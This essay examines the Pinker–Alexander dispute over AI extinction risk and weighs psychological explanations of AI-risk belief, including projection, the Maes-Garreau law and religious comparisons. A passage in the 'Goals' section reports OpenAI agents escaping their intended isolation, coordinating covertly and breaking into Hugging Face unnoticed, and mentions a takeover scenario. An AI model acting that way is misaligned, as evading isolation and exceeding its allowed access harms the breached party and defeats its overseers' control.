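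This evidence is impressive, but it doesn't refute Pinker's claim that intelligence consists of mechanisms. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any general ability behind it. Suppose that the mind has 100 small mechanisms, which are equally important and vary independently from person to person, and that each test draws on 70 of them at random. On average, two tests will share 49 of the mechanisms, so their scores will have a correlation of about

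49 / 70 = 0.7

Scores on all the tests then correlate positively, even though the mind contains only separate mechanisms. Pinker and Alexander can both believe in g and in separate mechanisms without contradiction.

How much a single factor explains also depends on which minds are in the sample. Among children aged four to fourteen, age would explain most of the variation in height, vocabulary and running speed, because all three increase as children grow up. That doesn't mean a larger vocabulary makes a child taller. Language models from GPT-2 to GPT-6 likewise differ mainly in size and amount of training, so almost all the skills that training improves will rise together.

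Alexander could accept this, because his own theory is that AI intelligence depends on the number of adjustable values in a model and the amount of data it learns from. His forecast only requires that companies can keep increasing whatever raises all the scores together. But the comparison with children shows where he could be wrong. Benchmarks contain only tasks that someone could write down and mark. If running a factory for ten years takes an ability that size and data don't improve, the factor won't reveal it. Alexander answers that the models with the best scores are also better at "fuzzy" things such as awareness of their situation, acting on their own and keeping at long tasks. If that continues, there will be fewer and fewer kinds of task where a missing ability could go unnoticed.

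Hanania had noticed the connection with g in 2023. He suggested to Pinker that quarrels over IQ, in which some people make what Hanania considers ridiculous objections to g, had primed the other side to imagine a single scale of intelligence running across species and on to machines. This is another guess about psychology. Alexander's letter does move from human IQ to rats and then to language models, but he gives evidence at each step, and that evidence doesn't depend on why he looked for it.

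### Super-sized machines

Alexander's other reply draws on a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues. *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because size isn't one quantity. A snake can be dozens of feet long but only a few inches high, and a bubble can have a large surface but enclose very little. The parody concludes that it is unsophisticated to call machines "bigger" than people. Alexander points out that a cruise ship is still bigger than a person. He says words like "bigger" and "smarter" are vague in close cases but perfectly useful in extreme ones.

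The joke works because a cruise ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so nobody has to decide how much length counts against width, as they would with the snake. When one thing exceeds another on every measure, people can rank the two without a common scale. An AI that was better than people at every mental task would therefore be more intelligent than people, whatever intelligence turns out to be, so the claim that superintelligence makes no sense is wrong.

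Today's systems are still more like the snake. Alexander agrees that they beat people at some things and lose at others, but he expects them to keep improving until they surpass people even at what they now do badly. The parody can't support that forecast. But the case for AI risk doesn't require an AI that beats people at everything. One that was far better than people at hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons research would be alarming even if it wrote bad poetry.

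A recent essay, *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman on "linearly increasing intelligence" and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. The essay objects that such claims require a scale with equal steps, which nobody has shown to exist. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by which can scratch which, but the step in hardness from corundum at 9 to diamond at 10 is much larger than the step from 8 to 9. This is a good objection to extending a straight line on a graph to predict the year in which AI will reach a given level. But Alexander's basic argument requires only a ranking, since he claims that later models will be better than earlier ones and eventually better than people.

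Benchmark scores are less relevant to the other half of Pinker's objection, that knowledge comes only from observation and experiment. Cleverness can reduce the number of experiments needed, but only up to a point. If one of 64 parts is faulty, and a test can show whether any chosen group of parts contains it, testing the parts one at a time may take 63 tests. Testing half of them, then half of whichever group contains the fault, and so on, takes six. No intelligence can guarantee an answer in fewer, because five yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 32 possibilities.

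A superintelligence would presumably be very good at choosing experiments, and it could learn a lot from published results that no one has combined. It would still have to wait for some physical processes, such as cells growing or metal cooling. Pinker's point therefore counts much more against an AI that works out all of physics in an afternoon than against one that does research ten times as fast as people, which would be enough to worry Alexander.

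### Goals, power stations and odds

In the same letter Pinker called most doom scenarios "preposterous", starting with the paperclip machine that uses people's bodies as raw material. According to IT之家, he argued that the story confuses intelligence with a desire for dominance and assumes a system that madly pursues one goal. The first objection repeats the alpha-male claim. A reader of Hanania's newsletter had already given the advocates' usual answer to that claim in 2023, adding that people may be unable to tell what goals an AI has.

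The second reason is better. Engineers can build systems that balance several aims, and most useful systems already do. But an incident in July 2026 makes the single-minded machine seem less far-fetched. According to Singal, OpenAI had meant to isolate a large number of AI agents from one another in a training environment, but they found a way to communicate and worked together to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI didn't notice until Hugging Face told it. Singal calls this a small version of the paperclip story, since the agents pursued their task single-mindedly and regardless of the law.

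One agent asked another to go ahead only if it accepted permanent death. This fits instrumental convergence, which treats staying alive as a means to a goal, so a group of agents may reasonably sacrifice one member to get the task done. It doesn't resemble the behavior of an alpha male or look like a survival instinct. The incident doesn't show that any of the agents had plans beyond the task.

Alexander and Pinker also disagree about how much control people could lose to AI. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire that awards points to both men in the novelist's voice, picks out two of the exchanges. Pinker counts it as insurance that AI depends on chips and electricity which people produce. Alexander expects people to hand over control themselves. The dependence does protect people for now, because a machine that killed the staff of the power stations would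 soon stop, but the protection lasts only as long as people run the stations. In the AI 2027 scenario that Pinker quotes at the start of his November essay, the AI covers the prairies with its own factories and solar panels before it turns against anyone.

The other exchange is about whether a machine can have goals that its builders never intended. Alexander believes it can. They also argue about machine suffering. Alexander mentions a "pain vector" inside AI systems, and Pinker finds concern for their suffering "depraved", but the danger to humans doesn't depend on whether machines can feel anything.

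Pinker dismisses the advocates' probabilities as "moods with decimal points". Michael Shermer likewise asked where such "precise-sounding estimates" come from when Pinker appeared on his podcast (Shermer 2026, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*). The criticism is partly fair, since Alexander's figures are round numbers that he has said he can't fully justify. But the decision about what to do rarely depends on the exact probability. With eight billion people alive, even a 2 per cent chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths. Freitas-Groff made a similar point in 2018 about modest spending on a small risk.

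Pinker isn't always careful with numbers himself. He reports that Alexander puts the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three, but those are estimates from different years. The higher one is older, from 2023, so Alexander has become less worried. Pinker also quotes a passage from AI 2027 in which the killing takes place in mid-2030, then tells readers that it gave 2027 as the most likely year, "about six weeks from now". A hurried reader would think Alexander had predicted human extinction in 2027.

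Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than the tone of their dispute suggests. Pinker takes seriously the risks from bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper restraints, and Robbins observes that both men call the technology dangerous and want governments to regulate it. Alexander also wants limits on computing power and an international agreement to slow AI down.

### Who insulted whom

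In another post on 20 September, Alexander gave his view of Pinker's contribution to the public discussion. He wrote that Pinker had said, or had boosted other people saying, that the advocates fear AI only because they are male and that nobody can trust them because they live "unconventional lifestyles". He added that Pinker had called them paranoid and insensitive to people who worry about nearer dangers, and had suggested laughing them out of the room.

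Pinker denied that he had ever criticised Alexander, publicly disagreed with him, or called him "paranoid" or a "weird moron". He apologised for any accidental offence and said that Alexander was taking criticism of an idea as criticism of a person.

The remark that "we're only scared of AI because we're male" comes from Pinker's alpha-male claim. It is a crude version of his complaint, which was about the kind of mind people imagine when they picture a dangerous AI. But it has some basis, because Pinker attributed the advocates' fear to a psychological mistake, projection.

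The 2023 passage is harder to reconcile with Pinker's denial. He wrote that the bad habit of chaining assumptions is "an occupational hazard" of belonging to a community "that distinguishes itself by raw brainpower". He was describing a group, so it is true that he didn't attack Alexander by name. But Alexander is probably that group's most widely read writer and could hardly have assumed that the criticism excluded him. In Pinker's defence, he was criticising a fault in reasoning that readers can check for in the advocates' arguments, though his comment about brainpower doesn't help them do so.

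Pinker's own writing gives less support to other charges. He argued in 2018 that exotic scenarios dilute the urgency of climate change and nuclear war, which is a claim about attention and doesn't accuse anyone of callousness. Neither that argument nor the 2023 passage mentions lifestyles or paranoia, so those charges depend on what he passed on from other people. Passing on an insult is milder than writing one, but a famous professor who does so still helps spread it.

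An interview's title and introduction can also insult AI-risk advocates, apart from anything Pinker says. The Singju Post (2024) transcribed an interview with him titled "Why Smart People Believe Stupid Things". The host, Michael Moynihan, announced "the moral panic around AI" as one of the topics, right after conspiracy theories.

Alexander was unfair in turn when he described Pinker's main contribution as insults. Pinker had been publishing arguments on the subject since 2018, and Alexander had taken part in the discussion of GPT-3 in which Pinker offered some of them. Alexander's letter is at least as personal as anything in the passages he objects to. He tells Pinker he would like to "watch you squirm", and he says before he begins that he will impugn Pinker's honour.

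## Explanations from personality and private motive

Besides Pinker's alpha-male explanation, critics have traced the fear of superintelligence to vanity about intelligence, anxiety about status, the habits of company founders, the wish to live forever, nervous temperaments and the character of Yudkowsky himself. None of these explanations can show that a premise of the argument is false, but they are still factual claims, and anyone who makes one should give evidence for it. For each explanation, the table gives a pattern that we should find if it is right.

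| Explanation | What should turn up if it is right |
|---|---|
| Clever people overrate cleverness | People who prize intelligence most fear AI most, even among those who know the same arguments |
| Men fear losing their rank | Men worry more than women in the same line of work |
| Founders see their own conduct in the machine | The fear starts among founders and is strongest in the most ruthless |
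| Believers hope to escape death | The older the forecaster, the sooner AI arrives |
| Anxious minds fasten on doom | Believers were more anxious than other people before they heard the argument |
| Yudkowsky's self-image shaped the movement | Belief spreads from him, and his followers share his estimates |

All but the last of these describe large numbers of people, so a few vivid examples can't establish them. The last begins with Yudkowsky, and his essays and the memories of people who know him might show that he thinks very highly of himself. To explain a whole movement this way, a critic also has to show how Yudkowsky's opinion of himself changed what thousands of other people believe.

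### Founders and their reflection

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the best-known version of the explanation from business in his BuzzFeed essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He began with Elon Musk, who had told American governors that summer that AI threatens the existence of civilisation. Musk's example, which *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022) quotes from the essay, was an AI with the harmless-sounding job of picking strawberries. The AI keeps redesigning itself to do the job better, which leads to disaster.

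Chiang likened a superintelligence that pursues one quantity and lets nothing stand in its way to a company pursuing growth. He argued that billionaires such as Musk and Bill Gates expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because they ran their own businesses that way, and that they have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". Salon (2017) introduced Chiang's essay with the political theorist Fredric Jameson's remark that people find it easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism. On Chiang's account, Silicon Valley can imagine the end of the world only by picturing an extreme form of capitalism.

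In the essay, Chiang also makes an argument about AI itself, which *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017) quotes. He says the notion of superintelligence is so vague that one could just as easily imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems no human can understand. His mathematician closely resembles Bostrom's machine that only calculates pi, and Chiang doesn't say why it would be any less dangerous.

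Scott Alexander replied a month later in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies and imagined AIs can both increase one quantity while ignoring the rest of what people value. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. But he objected to using this similarity as evidence that the danger from AI is unreal, just as calling the Pentagon's budget a black hole is no reason to doubt that black holes exist.

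Alexander, a psychiatrist, says he is very reluctant to conclude that a patient is projecting unless he knows the patient well. He describes a woman who thinks her husband hates their children. An amateur therapist suggests that she may unconsciously hate them herself, but the husband turns out to be abusing them. Alexander also applies the method to physics to show how easily anyone can find resemblances between a thinker's life and ideas. By this method, Einstein imagined stars that suck in everything around them because he was a superstar who drew money away from the humanities.

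The history of the idea is a stronger objection to Chiang's explanation than the parody is. Alexander points out that when Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed the theory, Bostrom was at Oxford and Yudkowsky, he thinks, was living in Chicago. David Chalmers and Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the tycoons did, and Good, writing in the 1960s, was a statistician. Projection by founders therefore can't explain where the fear came from. It might still explain why the fear appealed to Musk, but not why Jensen Huang, who pursues growth at his company as eagerly as any founder, stays calm.

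Several of Alexander's readers thought he had misread Chiang's essay. They thought Chiang was warning about capitalism and using AI as a way to examine it, so his argument didn't depend on AI being safe. One of them added that the two dangers are linked, because companies that put money first are the most likely to build a runaway AI. Alexander had also said he would reply to an argument about AI itself when Chiang made one, and a commenter pointed out that Chiang already had, in the passage about the genie and the mathematician.

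Chiang later made that kind of argument at length in a New Yorker article against the intelligence explosion. In an interview quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he said that most fears about technology are "best understood as fears or anxiety about how capitalism will use technology". In his 2017 explanation, the frightened people were owners who saw themselves in the machine, whereas in the interview they could be anyone an owner might harm. The earlier explanation predicts the most fear among company leaders and the later one the most fear among staff, so a survey of a few large companies could help to choose between them.

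### Just in time to live for ever

Researchers have tested the hope of escaping death more thoroughly than any other motive in the table. Interest in it began when Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab noticed that some of her colleagues wanted to copy their minds into computers. They expected the first superhuman AI to invent the technology, so they thought they only had to stay alive until then. Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, reports that these colleagues were all men. Maes suspected that women feel this wish less because pregnancy and birth give them a more physical way to copy themselves.

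In 1993 Pattie Maes gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, she had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted mind copying, and compared the dates they predicted with the years they would turn seventy. Brooks said the years matched for every one of them. Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data. The journalist Joel Garreau later noticed the same hope attached to other technologies. Kevin Kelly, of Wired magazine, drew on both observations to propose a law that most favourable predictions about future technology fall just inside the lifetime of the person who makes them.

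Kelly made his own collection of predictions about the Singularity, the moment when superhuman AI makes the future impossible to imagine. In half the cases, the predicted date fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming he lived to 100. This is weak support for the law, because under that assumption a forty-year-old could name any date in the next sixty years and count as a success. For the law to hold, the dates must cluster near the end of the predictor's life.

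It also has to do better than the rival rule of thumb that AI is always about twenty years away. Here is what the two rules imply for people who expect to die at 80.

| Age of forecaster | Years until AI, if the law holds | Years until AI, if it is always twenty years away |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 70 | 10 | 20 |

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, checked both. They worked at Bostrom's institute and at Yudkowsky's, so they were testing a charge that critics often bring against their own side. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where the predictor had given a range. In 55 cases he and Sotala could estimate how long the predictor would live,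 and they calculated

gap = predicted year of AI − expected year of death

The Maes-Garreau law holds that people tend to predict a technology will arrive just before the end of their own expected lifetime, which implies a gap close to zero between the two dates. Armstrong and Sotala found a gap of five years or less, in either direction, in only 12 of 55 AI predictions (22 per cent), and concluded that the evidence doesn't support the law.

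Whether 22 per cent is low depends on how many would land there by luck, a figure they don't give. If the gaps were spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after it, a ten-year window would catch about

55 × 10 / 60 ≈ 9

Twelve is slightly more than nine, but chance alone would often produce a difference that size. Some of the real gaps were wider than thirty years, so the fair comparison is lower than nine, and the data are compatible with slight bunching. In *AI timeline predictions*, a blog post on the same data, Armstrong says that people of about fifty might be slightly more inclined to predict AI just within their lifetimes, but he calls the effect very weak. A man of fifty-five who says "twenty-five years" out of habit will also fit the law, even if he hasn't considered when he will die.

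Other counts give similar results. If everyone lives to 80, then 31 of the 65 usable predictions in the database put AI within the predictor's lifetime and 34 put it later. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* compares predictors' ages with the number of years they predicted until AI. The law implies a strong negative correlation, because older people have fewer years left. The correlation was −0.017, so age accounts for about 0.03 per cent of the variation.

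Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, used the published data to track down a serious mistake in the paper. Armstrong and Sotala had reported that experts and non-experts make indistinguishable predictions, but the spreadsheet column they used recorded how people had reached their predictions, so several people appeared in both groups. Both men accepted the correction. The lifespan test doesn't use that column, and neither does the count of predictions that fit the rival rule (34 of the 95 put AI between 16 and 25 years away).

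Armstrong and Sotala also mention a motive for that pattern. A forecaster who says "twenty years" makes his work sound relevant and will probably have retired before anyone can prove him wrong. In Armstrong's corrected breakdown, which Grace prints, 54 per cent of predictions by people trying to build general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent of those by other AI researchers. Such a motive could explain the difference, but people who expect general AI soon also have the best reason to choose that career, and the figures can't show whether the expectation or the career came first.

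This evidence counts against one form of wishful thinking among AI forecasters, including optimists such as Ray Kurzweil. It is much less relevant to people who expect extinction. Someone who thinks AI will kill everybody gains nothing by predicting that it will arrive a year before his own death, and wishful thinking would surely lead him to pick a later date. AI Impacts suggests that the law may still hold for predictions about mind copying or the Singularity, which could save the forecaster's life. It also suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner. That would be a better test of wishful thinking because it compares optimists directly with AI-risk advocates.

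### Anxious men who like to think

The idea that predictions of doom attract anxious people has some support from medicine. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, suggests that a habit of expecting catastrophe and a low tolerance of uncertainty may reinforce distress about AI and human survival. It adds that warnings from prominent experts may strengthen such fears. However, the review is about distress, whereas critics usually want to explain why advocates believe in the risk, and an advocate can believe in it without being distressed. The belief can also cause the anxiety, since a person who has come to believe in a 20 per cent chance of extinction has reason to be anxious.

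The best data come from effective altruists, who are more likely than most people to rank AI among the world's biggest problems. Their 2018 annual survey included optional personality questions, and 1,602 people answered at least some of them. The men scored lower than other men their age on neuroticism, the tendency to worry and get upset easily, though they should have scored high if such movements attract anxious people. The gap was about 0.4 standard deviations for men in their twenties, so if scores follow a bell curve, the typical man in that group scored lower than roughly 65 per cent of men his age.

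That is some evidence against the anxiety explanation, but it doesn't refute it. The questionnaire had only two questions for each trait, so the scores are rough, and many effective altruists care mainly about poverty or animals. A more direct test compares effective altruists with one another. Respondents had rated both near-term causes, such as global poverty, and long-term ones, such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Neuroticism didn't reliably predict a preference for long-term causes. The clearest link was with perspective-taking, the habit of imagining how things look to someone else, which was slightly lower among people who favoured long-term causes. A separate analysis of nearly 1,200 responses compared those who put AI safety first with those who would give it nothing. The first group was not more open to new experience, though the analyst had expected it to be.

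A later survey included more of the people critics have in mind. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers about 375 people, of whom about 125 were alignment researchers. Its effective altruists scored as more neurotic, agreeable and outgoing than those surveyed in 2018, but the two surveys used different questions, so the differences may have little to do with the people. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on the researchers separately.

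The 2018 answers also bear on the charge that clever people overrate cleverness, which Pinker came close to making when he wrote about an occupational hazard of raw brainpower. Respondents scored near the top of the scale for enjoying difficult thinking, so the description of the group seems right. But nearly everyone scored high, so the scores can explain little about who fears AI. Liking to think also isn't the same as believing that a sufficiently good thinker could take over the world. A researcher could test the charge by asking people how far they think intelligence explains success in politics or war, and checking whether their answers predict their views on AI.

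LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten also survey their readers. These surveys are useful for describing the readers, but self-selection makes them unreliable for explaining why people hold their beliefs. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 100 worry about AI and 200 enjoy abstract puzzles, and that the two are unrelated, so 20 people do both. A website that attracts everyone who does either has 280 readers. The 180 readers who don't worry about AI all enjoy puzzles, because that is what drew them to the site, but only 20 of the 100 worriers do. A survey of the site would therefore suggest that people who dislike puzzles are more likely to worry about AI, even though the two are unrelated among the 1,000 people. A larger sample would not correct this bias. The cleanest method would be to measure people's temperaments before they encounter the argument and then see who accepts it.

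Critics who attribute worry about superintelligence to men's fear of losing status seldom offer the comparisons needed to support that explanation. Maes and Pinker both started from the fact that the advocates were men. But if nine out of ten people in a field are men and sex has no effect on worry, about nine out of ten of both its worriers and its sceptics will be men. The sceptics Chollet, LeCun and Pinker are men too. Showing that fear of losing status drives the belief would require comparing men and women with the same training, and men who have a lot of standing to lose with men who have little.

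### An insider's diagnosis

One psychological explanation for predictions of doom comes from inside the rationalist community, in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 essay by someone who joined in 2011. The writer's parents had grown up with warnings that the air would soon be unbreathable, and they greeted later alarms about overpopulation and the millennium bug with "This again." The father believed that people who can't face their own deaths suppress the fear and then see it in the world around them.

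Together with Kelly's law, this shows that the fear of death can be used to explain very different beliefs. Maes used it to explain why men expect a machine that will make them immortal, and the writer's father used it to explain why people expect the end of the world. Since it fits both beliefs equally well, we can't use it to predict which one a frightened person will adopt.

The writer prefers a different story, in which many very clever people carry a hurt from before they could speak, something like a mother who wouldn't hold them. A baby in that state can only cry. The adult does the equivalent by describing a horrifying world, and others with the same hurt agree that it is horrifying. This feels like being heard, but it comforts nobody, so they all cry louder. The writer remembers explaining humanity's neglected problems to a stranger at a retreat, probably in 2015. The man said he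 didn't understand everything but could see that the writer was upset, and when he offered a hug, the writer burst into tears.

The essay is more careful than most outside diagnoses. It accepts that the AI problem is real and that much of the reasoning about it is sound. It also admits that the idea would be hard to disprove and that someone who is quite sure about AI has good reason to ignore it. As a compromise, it proposes that the community stop and reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in 2028 still feels basically as it did in 2025.

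The first commenter to reply rejects the date, saying that most people with fairly short timelines consider 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so getting through 2028 unharmed would tell them little. The condition is also hard to apply. Since the essay appeared, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. An advocate would call that a change in the situation, while the writer might call it another example of alarm that always seems to be rising, and the essay gives no way to decide between them.

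If the trauma explanation is right, the alarm comes from a need that talking about AI can't satisfy, so good news shouldn't reduce it. Alexander's estimate of the risk has fallen since 2023, which doesn't fit that explanation. He is only one person, and one of the calmer ones, but the same check would work on anyone who has published estimates over several years.

### One man's opinion of himself

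RationalWiki, a website that criticises pseudoscience, and the bloggers Alexander Kruel and Dale Carrico have connected the movement's character to Yudkowsky's exalted view of his own role. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, which is friendlier to the movement, gives them some support. The writer recalls that newcomers in 2011 were excited about becoming Beisutsukai, the master reasoners of Yudkowsky's fiction, and hoped to make humanity saner. The Center for Applied Rationality ran workshops for this purpose, which the writer considers good but says did not turn anyone into Ender Wiggin, the boy genius of a science fiction novel. The writer also asks members to stop calling other people "normies" and "NPCs", a term for video game characters that no human controls.

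Yudkowsky's idea of what a thinker should be seems to have shaped how the community talked and what it hoped for, but it is much harder to show that it explains the belief about AI. Good published his paper before Yudkowsky was born. If followers simply absorbed their leader's convictions, their estimates should also cluster near his, but Alexander and Christiano took up his question and arrived at far lower estimates.

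Kruel, at least, went beyond psychology and interviewed AI researchers about the risk. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite his 2015 interview with the computer scientist Michael Littman, who thought raising awareness was fine but compared designing specific safety measures to trying to "engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". Advocates can answer that objection, unlike a remark about Yudkowsky's vanity.

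### Explaining the critics

Advocates can also attribute their critics' views to private motives. LeCun and Goertzel have spent their careers building AI, and neither would want to learn that his life's work endangers everybody. If such motives shaped researchers' views, those closest to the most powerful systems should be the least worried, but several are worried, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a warning.

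Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy distinguish sceptics, who accept that AI poses some risk but question how much, from denialists, who disregard the dangers and hold that the chance of harm is negligible. The second definition combines an attitude with a conclusion, so someone who studied the argument for ten years and decided that the chance was negligible would count as a denialist along with someone who never looked at it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also attribute the lack of urgency to "a lack of education", yet the doubters they cite include Littman, Andrew Ng and Rodney Brooks, who know a great deal about AI. If these three are wrong, ignorance of the subject is an unlikely reason.

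In a 2026 essay from a laboratory at Boston University, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues argue that writers, artists and academics have a strong wish to condemn language models, which threaten their incomes and their standing as clever people, and so they grab whatever arguments are at hand. They quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who says that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. They acknowledge that none of this refutes the critics, and then examine the critics' arguments one by one. On the environment, for example, they calculate that a year of heavy chatbot use produces about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the average American is responsible for 14 tonnes.

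Kumar and colleagues write about complaints that chatbots are unreliable, polluting and built on theft. Their explanation doesn't apply to people who doubt the argument that AI could cause human extinction. A novelist who hates AI has as much motive to call it lethal as to call it useless, and Kumar and colleagues' own essay lists human extinction among the worries that deserve more attention.

A self-described sceptic of AI risk has offered a kinder account of why so much criticism of the advocates is careless or rude. In this account, most people who doubt the risk see little reason to argue against it, so those who do tend to be the angry ones. The sceptic gives the example of a man who has never thought about God. Two polite Christians come to his door with leaflets and answer his questions well. He waits to hear from atheists before deciding, but none come, because people who don't believe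 in God rarely think it worth going door to door to say so. The atheists he finds online are mostly angry, and he concludes that the Christians must be right.

The sceptic calls this a motivation gap and thinks it applies to AI. Anyone who believes that extinction is likely has a strong reason to organise, write and prepare replies to every objection. Most people who find the argument weak read an article or two and move on. The few who stay to argue tend to have some other motive, such as political hostility, dislike of the people involved, or the fun of mocking a strange idea. Criticism would therefore tend to be poor whether or not the advocates are right, so its poor quality is hardly evidence in their favour.

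There is an exception when someone stands to lose from the advocates' plans. People who deny climate change are wrong but well organised, partly because fossil fuel companies that stood to lose billions funded them. The same reasoning suggests looking for careful criticism of the AI argument among people who are paid to produce it or who would lose from the advocates' plans, and some of the examples fit. Universities pay philosophers such as Thorstad and Müller to examine arguments whether or not they feel strongly about them, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run an AI company that a worldwide ban would put out of business.

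## Comparisons with religion, and what observers inside the community found

Several scholars of religion have written about AI. They ask whether the hopes and fears around superintelligence follow the same pattern as older beliefs about the end of the world, and few of them examine the five premises. Cegłowski made the comparison with religion humorously, but the scholars name the features they are comparing, so readers can check whether those features apply to AI-risk advocates. Anthropologists and journalists have also visited some of these advocates.

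### Purified bodies

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, says in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) that early Jewish and Christian writing about the apocalypse has three main features. The writers feel alienated from the world they live in, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies so that they can live there. Geraci finds the same features in popular science books about robots and AI, where they carry the authority of science.

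The comparison closely fits the people he has in mind, such as the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who look forward to a paradise that machines will create. Kurzweil has said that once people upload their brains to the cloud, they will be funnier, sexier and better at music.

But Moravec and Kurzweil are optimists. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) is also about the belief that people will copy their minds into brilliant machines, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, leaving nobody to enjoy the new world. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) applies Geraci's thesis to people who expect doom, and there is some basis for doing so. Yudkowsky started out wanting to speed up the creation of superintelligence, and he still hopes that a safe one could help humanity settle other solar systems before the sun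 dies, so he does have a heaven in mind. But a longing for heaven would more naturally explain wanting to build the machine than wanting to ban it.

Geraci later compared India with the United States. *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, an extract from his book published by ThePrint, traces the salvation promised by science and technology to Christian theology. If the fear of AI also owes much to Christianity, a test should find that engineers who grew up in Christian cultures are more afraid than engineers with the same training who grew up elsewhere.

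Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, say that AI can be seen as a millenarian project, like waiting for the second coming, because AI with general human abilities always seems to lie in the future. That comparison has weakened as more AI systems have been released. Anyone can compare GPT-3 with its successors, whereas people who await the second coming have no earlier versions to test. Scott Aaronson grants that the warnings sound like an apocalyptic religion and that Yudkowsky comes across as a prophet. But after OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes problem (for a version in which an outside force drives the fluid), he wrote that believing in the machine god now is "sort of like accepting Jesus after he's returned to earth".

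### The basilisk

Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, has observed believers as well as studied books. She attended a two-day conference in Britain on transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. She also lurked on LessWrong, reading the discussions without taking part.

About 60 people came to the conference, most of them young white men studying philosophy or science. One speaker wanted to phase out suffering by redesigning the human mind. The organisers were looking for a single rule from which all other ethical decisions would follow. When Singler told them that this sounded rather like a god, they strongly denied it. She classes the conference as an example of "existential hope".

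Her example of despair is Roko's basilisk. In 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko argued that a superintelligence devoted to human welfare might punish people who had known it was possible and hadn't helped build it. It could do this even after they died, by tormenting simulated copies of them. Anybody who hears the argument becomes a possible target, so the idea is named after a mythical creature that kills people who look at it. Yudkowsky wrote that Roko's post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers, and he banned the subject, which probably helped make the idea famous.

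*Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, Singler's article on the episode, connects it with older religious arguments and calls it an example of implicit religion, meaning religious patterns among people who don't consider themselves religious. The obvious ancestor is Pascal's wager, which some LessWrong members recognised at the time. Pascal argued that it is worth betting on God even if he probably doesn't exist, because the prize is infinite. In general, a precaution that costs C is worth taking if

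p × L > C

where p is the probability of the disaster and L is the loss it would bring. If L is infinite, any p above zero will do. That is why the wager looks like a trick, and why critics who hear "tiny chance, enormous stakes" suspect the same trick in the case for AI risk. But Alexander's p is 20 per cent. A person who believed that figure would want precautions for the sake of people already alive, with no infinite stakes at all. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, makes the same point about advocates generally: hardly any of them think the chance is one in a billion and reorganise their lives around it anyway.

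The basilisk is also an inaccurate account of the argument. It involves an AI whose goal is human flourishing and which tortures some people to achieve it, whereas the five premises concern an AI whose goals conflict with human survival, and none of them involves punishment. The episode is good evidence about LessWrong in 2010, where one strange argument frightened some readers so badly that the site's founder banned it.

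Singler also draws on the site's 2016 survey, in which 84 per cent of those who answered a question about religion held no religious views, while only 30 per cent came from families with none. So most had probably moved away from their family's religion, and old religious habits could have survived. But the same would be true of many atheists who have never worried about AI, and Singler doesn't compare the two groups.

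Singler adapts an idea from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who connected taboo with "matter out of place". She suggests that people fear AI as "mind out of place", a mind where they don't expect one. Her explanation fits the Twitter users she quotes, who in 2018 watched a video of a humanoid robot leaping over obstacles and joked nervously about the Terminator films. It fits the advocates less well, because Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous whether or not anyone sees a mind in it.

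### A family tree

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace both AI utopians and AI doomsayers to the same family of ideas, which they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope that new kinds of mind will spread through space, singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and longtermists believe effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

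*The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by Gebru's institute, DAIR, says the values behind the push for AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". Gebru and Torres made the case in a 2024 paper. According to Jaiswal (2025) in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they read texts by leading figures in the movement, investigative reports on its money and organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

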